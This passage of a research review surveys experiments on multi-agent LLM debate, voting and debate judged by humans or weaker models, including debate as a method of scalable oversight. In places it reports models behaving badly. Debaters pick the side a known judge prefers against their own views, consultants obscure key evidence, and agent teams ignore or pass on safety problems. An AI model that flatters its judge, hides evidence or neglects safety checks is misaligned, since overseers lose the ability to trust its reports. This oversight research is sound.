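### Choosing when to ask for disagreement

The size of the first error predicts the harm fairly well, but a forecaster can't observe it in advance. Van de Calseyde and Efendić got similar results when they defined hard questions as those on which people's first guesses varied most, a measure that doesn't require knowing the answer. They suggest that a person's confidence or response time might also indicate when to take the disagreeing friend's perspective.

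For a model, the closest equivalent is the spread of several plain samples. If ten forecasts on the Doomsday Clock question range from 0.10 to 0.60, the model is less likely to be close to the right probability than if they all fall between 0.02 and 0.05. But samples can also agree because they share a mistake. A rule that requires disagreement only when samples vary would skip those questions, even though a different perspective could correct the mistake.

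Stated or measured confidence has a similar weakness. Lee found that even with room to reason, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers it had given a probability of at least 90%. Lee also tried steering models to keep their answers only where a classifier predicted they were right. The classifier scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time, but this selective steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Knowing exactly which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9 points.

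## Does exchanging arguments improve on pooling separate answers?

An experimenter with three models' answers to the Doomsday Clock question can average them immediately or first have each model read the other two answers and reply. The argument view predicts that replying helps, because one model may catch a mistake in another's answer. On the independence view, replying should help only if the models have different information. A fair test would compare this exchange with averaging as many separate answers as the same budget allows.

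### One round of debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tests a typical procedure, which follows Du and colleagues. Three agents first answer a question separately, each with a short list of reasons. In one question, they must choose what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the five options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". One agent might choose "wearing out" and the other two "falling apart".

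A program then sends each agent a new prompt containing the question, its own response and the other two responses. The prompt tells the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer, but doesn't ask it to object to anything. The first agent now has two lists of reasons for "falling apart" and only its own list for "wearing out". It may switch because it finds a better argument in the other responses, or just because it is outnumbered. After another such round, the program takes a majority vote.

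### Debate against a vote

Wynn and colleagues compared the vote after debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They tested ten groups of three agents, each a different combination of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of questions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions, even though it produced three times as many answers as the first vote used. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and accuracy hardly changed for three copies of GPT-4o mini, the strongest model. But it fell sharply in some groups with weaker members, such as one Llama and two Mistrals, which dropped from 40% to 28% on broad exam questions.

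*Beyond Symmetric Agents* compares debate with voting, allowing nine answers each. It tests 23 small open-weight models on 100 questions per task. The table shows average accuracy for a single answer, for three copies of a model that debate over three rounds, and for a vote among nine separate answers.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
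| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Broad exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beats a single answer on the last three tasks, and this comparison made debate popular. Compared with a vote over nine samples, debate differs significantly only on common-sense questions, where the vote does better. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

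In this experiment, debate transcripts from models that write long chains of reasoning sometimes exceeded the model's input limit, and the software cut them off without warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before the researchers fixed this, and about equal afterwards. Cut-off transcripts may therefore explain some earlier reports that debate does harm.

The agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, and almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed-model groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. Debate can therefore correct mistakes, as the argument view holds, but on these tasks extra sampling corrected about as many with less computation.

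*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* similarly reports that debate only slightly beat voting on average, because its losses on some questions nearly cancelled its gains on others.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, reading other agents' answers seems to have made agents' own answers worse. The study tests debate, isolated self-correction, and a single agent prompted to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. These are the results on a set of difficult exam questions, with the tokens used per question in brackets.

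| Model | One answer | One longer answer | Isolated self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

For all three models, debate used the most tokens and did worse than isolated self-correction. One longer answer did at least as well as debate with a small fraction of the tokens, but not for Ministral on a set of hard maths problems. There, Ministral's accuracy fell from 24.7% to 18.7% with one longer answer and to 20.7% with debate, but rose to 48.3% with isolated self-correction.

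One possible reason for debate's poor showing is lack of room. If a model has W tokens for everything it reads and writes, the question and instructions take up q, and each message from another agent takes up m, then an agent in a group of n has

W − q − (n − 1)m

tokens left to reason with. With W at 4,000, q at 300 and m at 500, an agent working alone has 3,700 tokens, and an agent in a group of five has 1,700. *Think More or Read More?* tested 980 combinations of limit and group size, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest when the limit was tight and nearly disappeared when it was generous. The paper notes that Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite order in 2026 when each agent had its own token limit instead of a shared one. For current models with very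 large limits, lack of room is probably a minor problem, and the stronger objection to debate is that it costs more without being more accurate.

The best results for debate come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave three agents puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and some may do either. The agents had to work out each character's type from the characters' statements. Voting before they debated, the agents solved 17% of puzzles with four characters and 3% of those with eight. Voting after the debate, they solved 69% and 36%.

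These gains are far larger than any in the tables above, and puzzles of this kind suit debate because an agent can check a claim against the other statements. But the experiment had no control that used the same amount of compute without debate. With eight characters, each agent gave a first proposal, two replies per character and a final answer. That makes 18 replies per agent, or 54 for the group, compared with three for the vote before the debate. The agents discussed and revised their answer for one character at a time, so the gains could come from working through the puzzle in small steps, which one agent could do alone. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties, which could have added to the gains.

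### How agents abandon correct answers

Wynn and colleagues tracked every answer change in their debates. Most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong. Among the agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

Joining a majority can be reasonable. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 70% of the time. When they split two to one, the pair is right 70% of the time, so the third agent should switch. This calculation fails if the agents share a misconception, because the pair's agreement is then much weaker evidence than it appears.

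An outnumbered agent that gives in also leaves the result of the vote unchanged. With three agents, a correct majority can become a wrong one only if one of its members switches. Conformity mainly removes the dissent that could have corrected a wrong majority in a later round.

In the logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues measured how often agents in a wrong majority switched to the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of the groups. Agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Debate therefore depends on members being able to recognise a good argument from a minority, which weaker models mostly can't do.

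Wynn's group tried to stop agents from abandoning correct answers by telling them that each correct answer earned a payoff and that their goal was to maximise it. The idea came from political science, where paying survey respondents for correct answers reduces partisan bias. The agents still abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

### Different starting answers and stated confidence

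If debates fail because agents settle too quickly on a shared answer, more disagreement at the start might help. Zhu and colleagues ran five-round debates among five copies of a small model. Ordinary debate did worse than a vote among the first answers in 11 of 16 comparisons (two models on eight tests). Debate that started from the five most varied of ten sampled answers beat ordinary debate in 15 of the 16 comparisons and the vote in 11. A vote among all ten sampled answers would have been a fairer comparison.

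In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers barely predicted the gain from debating. The correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy in *Hear Both Sides*. Before each round, another model selects the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority answer, and passes on only those, word for word. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two that answered A receive only the argument for B. Averaged over six tasks, this method beat ordinary debate by 2 to 10 percentage points and a majority vote by 1 to 6, depending on which of four small models the researchers used. The agents also received a measure of each response's uncertainty and the result of the previous vote, so the selection may not explain all of the gain. The extra rounds and the selecting model also require more computation.

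In both experiments, the models had produced the minority answers without being told to oppose anything. The results support making sure agents see the disagreement that already exists, which is different from deliberately creating more.

Confidence could help agents decide whom to believe, but only if it indicates who is likely to be right. In the logic puzzles, Wu's group let agents see one another's self-reported confidence, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. Zhu's group compared their confidence training with training models only to choose the best answer. When both versions started from varied answers, the one trained with confidence was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. This is reasonable evidence that confidence adds a small benefit beyond training models to choose the best answer.

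### Forecasters that read one another's reasoning

Most of these tests use exam questions and small models. For forecasts, exchanging arguments would have to improve on a simple average of separate answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that Brier scores improved sharply as the number of independent forecasts rose from one to five, and a little more up to 15. Minor variations on simple averaging brought no meaningful improvement. Averaging also makes forecasts more coherent. Models sometimes give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, these errors shrank by about half.

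*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether discussion adds anything to such pooling. It used all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters held in the second quarter of 2025. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended before the questions appeared.

Three models first forecast each question separately. Each then received all three forecasts with their reasoning, and instructions to review and criticise them before giving an updated probability. The group's forecast was the median of the three, both before and after this exchange. Some groups had three different models and others had three copies of the same one. The researchers also extracted three pieces of background information per question from comments on Metaculus. In some groups every model got all three pieces,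 and in others each model got a different one. The table gives the log loss (lower is better).

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model | shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model | divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

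The fall from 0.501 to 0.481 means the group's geometric mean probability for what actually happened rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. The published spread implies a 95% interval of about 0.004 to 0.036 for the improvement. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for running four tests, and with the usual correction the p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss significance. The similar change in the other mixed-model group makes a real effect more plausible, but that change varied too much between questions to be significant by itself.

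For copies of one model with shared information, the same calculation gives a range from an improvement of 0.007 to a worsening of 0.047, which excludes a benefit as large as the one in the mixed groups. When the copies have divided information, the range is too wide to exclude a benefit of that size.

The updated forecasts also took twice as many calls. A control with the same number of calls would have drawn two separate forecasts from each model, and the results from *AIA Forecaster* suggest that this would have captured at least some of the gain. Before any discussion, the mixed groups' first forecasts already had a log loss 0.024 to 0.042 lower than those of the same-model groups, so using different models helped at least as much as discussion did.

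Discussion did not help most when each model held different information, although Schneider and Schramm had expected it to. This is probably because the information was of little use. Giving it to a model did not significantly improve the forecasts the model made on its own. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about groups whose members each have useful information that the others lack.

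Discussion had no clear effect on calibration. Curves plotting stated probability against observed frequency mostly overlapped before and after the exchange, and where they differed, they did so in no consistent direction. The largest difference, in same-model groups with shared information, came mainly from forecasts near 80%. The 202 questions were spread over the whole range of probabilities, so each point on the curves rests on few cases, and a modest change in calibration could easily go unnoticed.

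### Short conversations between different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found larger benefits in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They adapted a procedure from experiments with people, in which small groups discuss a question and agree on an answer. Each group consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models first answered separately, then exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. They were instructed to try to reach consensus, but in most of the studies each model then gave its own final answer.

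In the first study, the models estimated how many plastic disks a jar held in each of 14 photographs. The counts ranged from 38 to 589. Squared error on a logarithmic scale was 0.195 for the average of a group's three separate estimates and 0.164 for its consensus, which means a typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. The estimates were still poor, but the improvement was consistent. Averaging 36 separate estimates was also less accurate than averaging the conclusions of 12 groups, so drawing more samples from the same three models would not have matched the consensus's accuracy.

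In one condition, models saw the other two estimates and revised their own without discussion. Their answers improved, but less than they did after conversation. This suggests that the messages contained something useful beyond the estimates. The difference could also come from the extra rounds, since conversation gave each model several chances to reconsider and the numbers-only condition gave it one.

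The second study used 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, half accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10, and their consensus ratings predicted the conference's decisions better than the average of their separate ratings. The effect was smaller than in the first study, and the human decisions are an unreliable measure of quality.

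The last forecasting test covered the 2026 football World Cup. Before each stage, the models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and the 32 knockout matches, without access to news or search. The model groups' combined forecasts had lower Brier scores than the combined separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, although traders there knew about recent form and injuries.

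That is an impressive result for three small models, but 44 events from one tournament is a small sample. Each source was also scored on the probability it gave to the market's favourite, and favourites won 35 times. A conversation that only made the models surer of favourites would therefore have improved the score too. We can't tell from the Brier scores alone whether calibration improved.

In the jar study, three copies of any one model did no better after talking than the average of their separate estimates, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by between 4 and 6 to 1. A smaller test on 20 of the papers also found no gain for copies, but it did find a gain for mixed-model groups. There was no same-model control for the World Cup.

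Even in mixed groups, the best member's separate answers were often more accurate than the group's consensus. This was true of Gemini on the jars and the World Cup, and of Claude on the papers. Conversation may help such groups partly by moving weaker members' answers towards the strongest member's. That is still useful, because nobody knew in advance which model would be strongest, and Gemini was the least accurate of the three on the papers.

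*Beyond Symmetric Agents* gives a reason not to generalise from these results. In 80 mixed groups of small models, debate scored 1.0 percentage point lower than a vote among nine samples from the same three models, even though mixed groups overturned wrong majorities more often than copies of one model did (63.7% of cases against 42.9%). The tasks had exact answers, which suit voting. Debate may help more when the answer is a quantity or a probability and models can settle on a value between their first answers.

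### When one side has to disagree

Neither forecasting study assigned models to opposing sides. Schneider and Schramm told models to criticise and synthesise the forecasts, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues distinguish their cooperative procedure from debate between assigned positions. Their results support discussion among different models, but don't show whether telling one model to disagree would increase or reduce the benefit.

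Qian (2026) comes closest to testing this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* Groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three versions of GPT-5.6, or models from different developers. For each reply, Qian told the model to seek common ground, told it to stress-test the other's position, or gave it no guidance on tone. With each reply, the model also recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now preferred.

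Tone strongly affected what the models wrote, but their answers hardly changed. The models labeled 71% to 96% of their replies as strong agreement under the friendly instruction, and only 10% to 19% under the hostile one. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these labels mostly classified them the same way. Between 92% and 97% of the time, a model ended with the option it had chosen before the discussion.

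In another test, Qian privately instructed one model in a mixed pair to oppose the other's central conclusion, and it did so every time. The share of recipients that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but only 7.7% changed their option, compared with 6.4% in the original discussions. Qian could read the internal probabilities of two models. In one, forced opposition weakened support for the wording of its earlier position. On a scale from 1 to 7, its rating was 5.5 after the opposing argument, 6.3 after the original argument and 6.8 after neutral filler text. The other model's rating barely changed.

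These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their answers. Opinions on social issues may also be harder to shift than forecasts. Still, the experiment shows that a heated transcript is poor evidence that the models reconsidered their positions. These models also behaved differently from the older, smaller ones that gave up correct answers under pressure. Newer models may be less likely to change their answers, or the difference may come from the questions.

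When a model did concede a point, it often changed its answer. In one case, a model had overlooked how people ordinarily read the survey question, and the other model pointed this out. Qian suggests giving debaters different information, tools or settings, since models with the same prompt and knowledge rarely have new information to exchange.

Roles can also lower accuracy before any argument begins. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave debaters unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks, compared with debate without personas. The most varied personas reduced it less, which suggests that the harm came from playing a character rather than from variety. None of the personas had a side to defend, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of assigning debaters opposing sides.

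A direct test would give the same forecasting questions to the same mixed group of models and compare three arrangements using equal compute: separate forecasts, open discussion, and discussion in which some members must argue yes and others no. None of these experiments made that comparison. Liang and colleagues did assign a debater to disagree, but they used trick questions and compared the debate with a vote that may have been a weak baseline.

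Evidence from practical tasks also gives little reason to expect criticism to help by default. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examined why teams of cooperating agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having them criticise one another's work did not reliably fix this, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. The study measured safe behaviour rather than accuracy, but a forecasting group could fail in the same way if every member assumes that another has checked the base rate.

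## Does the correct side win when two sides argue before a judge?

Most of the debates in the last section ended with a vote among the debaters. When a neutral judge decides instead, opposed advocates help only if the false side is harder to argue. If a skilled advocate can make both answers sound equally good, the judge learns nothing from hearing both sides.

### Why lying might be harder

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge, who picks a winner. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

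One of their examples is about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob needs to know the right counts, but the judge doesn't.

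In harder cases, the honest debater may need far more computing power than anyone has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that in the original argument, the honest debater could run a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They designed debates in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many.

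The claim also depends on the debaters and the judge. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. The judge has to follow each step and give up a false belief when someone refutes it, which people often fail to do. Irving's group also expected the debaters to learn to debate well by training against copies of themselves, with rewards only for winning, but most later experiments just prompt existing models.

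This kind of debate suits forecasting poorly. Irving and his colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed, and the outcome of a future event is also hidden during the debate. Their debates also narrow to one checkable point, while a forecast usually combines many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only those where the confidence is overstated, but they did not test this.

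They also did not want to force anyone to lie, so in their version debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later researchers have usually assigned one debater the wrong answer so that they can measure how often the judge accepts it.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not.

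The control for debate is consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, as would a judge who never did. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds to hearing from one well-informed advocate.

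| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges who chose the wrong answer after consultancy most often did so because they had not got the key quotations from a consultant arguing for that answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment, where consultants obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence.

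Khan's group also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is good evidence that the correct side had an advantage on these questions, because extra skill helped it more than the wrong side. But the advantage depended on the verified quotations, because without them, the researchers say, a debater could invent a different story.

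### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate also beat letting the judge answer unaided, except with the weakest judge. But all the judges did even better when they read the article themselves.

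Debate helped much less on text questions with no hidden article. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse than when it answered directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Kenton's group think consultancy is an easy control to beat because its consultant is wrong half the time, so they also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions without an article or image, that answer was correct 84% of the time. Judges believed this consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Giving it an opponent helped judges notice many more of its wrong answers, but also made them reject more of its correct ones. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant alone. An opponent is therefore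 most useful when missing an error does more harm than rejecting a good answer.

### People who start with a mistaken belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debate can correct an existing false belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that US policy on these aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

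About half of the 507 non-expert participants held the false general belief. Participants chose a statement before and after a debate or a consultancy. Afterwards, one group answered a related question instead of the original one. Two other groups then discussed the debate, and the table gives their answers from just before that discussion.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
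| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first group's improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the rise may just be a return to normal. It finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

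Pooling the three groups that answered the question they had just seen debated gives stronger evidence. By the same calculation, these groups contained about 320 people, and their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. Accuracy did not improve further when people then discussed the debate with others (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Majority votes within small groups that had read the debates were right 62.5% of the time.

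*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit on a more contested subject. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued either both sides (debate) or one side (consultancy), using reference material, and participants could ask questions. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

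Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two. For participants with mainstream views, the published figures show where the benefit came from.

| Method | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Consultancy | 36% | 42% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than a single advocate did. It helped by protecting people from being talked out of correct answers.

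Even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they were right. When a consultant contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. Accuracy still fell in these sessions because participants had started with 140 correct answers and only 83 wrong ones. They abandoned about 71 of the correct answers and corrected 62 of the wrong ones.

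In both experiments, the advocates knew things the participants did not. Neither experiment compared debate with a neutral summary of the same facts, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the arguing.

### Why capable judges gain less

Carro's group gave the same debates to language models. The table shows judges with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
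|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma are statistically significant, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is just short of significance. For the first five models, the changes average almost exactly zero. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its decline was not specific to hearing two sides.

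A judge's starting accuracy explains part of the difference between people and models. The break-even rule for reconsidering an answer also applies to debate. To improve the accuracy of someone who is right half the time, debate only has to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one, but for a model that is right 85% of the time, it has to be nearly six times as likely. For Rahman's mainstream participants, it was only about three times as likely, and at their rates a judge that started at 85% would fall to about 80%. Capable judges may well keep correct answers more often than those participants did, but the example shows that debate can lower a good judge's accuracy even when it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one.

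Carro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a judge benefits most when it is moderately weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemma may be too weak to assess Opus's arguments. They offer this tentatively because they did not vary the gap in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a critic that works more like a checker than an advocate, so no debater has to argue falsely. According to Carro, debate helped in that setup only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

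Carro's group also told some model judges to hold the false general belief. For these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of their failure to revise may therefore come from following the first instruction.

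Judges with assigned beliefs then formed panels of three or seven and discussed the debate they had read. The researchers tracked how often a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer.

| Panel | Correct minority gave in | Incorrect minority gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges of mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
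| Seven judges of mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges with the correct answer gave in more often than judges with the wrong one, even though the correct judges had been more confident. The reverse happened in panels that mixed different models, but this reversal is statistically clear only for panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of seven copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%. When panels of three copies had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

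These results match the earlier finding that conversation helps mixed groups more than copies of the same model. But the mixed judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas. The experiment is also weak evidence that falsehood is more persuasive than truth, since the judges with wrong answers were told to believe something false.

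### Advocates who argue against their own view

A false case might also be harder to make because the advocate doesn't believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their views several times, in different wordings, and kept only questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own stated views, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners.

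All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, so the losing arguments were not obviously worse. Nemeth's work on human devil's advocates instead examined how listeners react when they know that a dissenter is insincere.

The judge's own opinions may explain the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued or how. If it usually shared the debaters' original views, arguments for those views would have won no matter who made them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that insincerity makes a model less convincing. It also can't show that the correct side wins, because the questions had no correct answers.

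Speaking order and knowledge of the judge can both bias a debate. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Having both sides write at the same time removes that advantage, although Kenton's group found that order made no significant difference to accuracy. Models that knew something about the judge's character often chose to argue for the side that judge would prefer, even against their own stated view.

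### Letting advocates concede

An advocate who can't concede must defend even a bad case to the end. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* uses game theory to explain the problem. If debaters care only about winning, one stable outcome is that both make whatever claims might help them and the judge sensibly ignores what they say. So the incentive to win can't guarantee that the judge learns anything.

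The paper compares three kinds of debate for finding errors in GPT-4's answers. In competitive debates, each model defends an assigned verdict. In consensus-seeking debates, the models revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debates, each model looks for evidence the other has missed, checks its own claims for weaknesses and accepts the other's correct points. It must also support its claims with quotations, which a program checks.

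The scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalise missed errors more than false alarms. In each pair, the first model also acted as judge.

| Pair | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
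| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The judge did much worse after a competitive debate than a single model did working alone. The debaters misstated what the task required and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed many real errors. Debaters who sought consensus tended to repeat each other and drop important disagreements.

Collaborative debate beat the better single model by two or three points in three of the four rows. It also beat repeated sampling and voting at matched cost, a stronger result than most debate methods in this report achieved. The checked quotations may explain much of the gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a cooperative attitude.

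In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on expert-level exam questions. They kept 620 questions on which two strong models disagreed without being told to and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. In a third condition, each model wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's. Two much weaker models acted as judges.

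| Condition | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Always following the better adviser | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two advisers at random would have been right 50% of the time. The correct side therefore had no advantage with these judges in a fixed debate, and the judges did better when they read the two models' separate arguments than when they read the models' replies to each other.

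Collaboration did better mainly because the models settled the question themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. The judge therefore had little effect on the result, which is a problem when the models agree on a wrong answer. On the hardest set of questions, one pair agreed on wrong answers so often that collaboration scored about 38%, compared with 57% for separate advisers. Collaboration also went from beating fixed debate to doing slightly worse than it when the judge was more capable. As in the World Cup experiment, much of the gain may have come from a weaker model deferring to a stronger one.

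### One system in every role

Suppose one model argues that the Doomsday Clock will reach 60 seconds or less, then argues that it won't, and then judges between the two arguments. Even in a new conversation, the judge has the same knowledge as the advocates, including any errors, and no better reasoning ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse under those conditions than when it answered directly.

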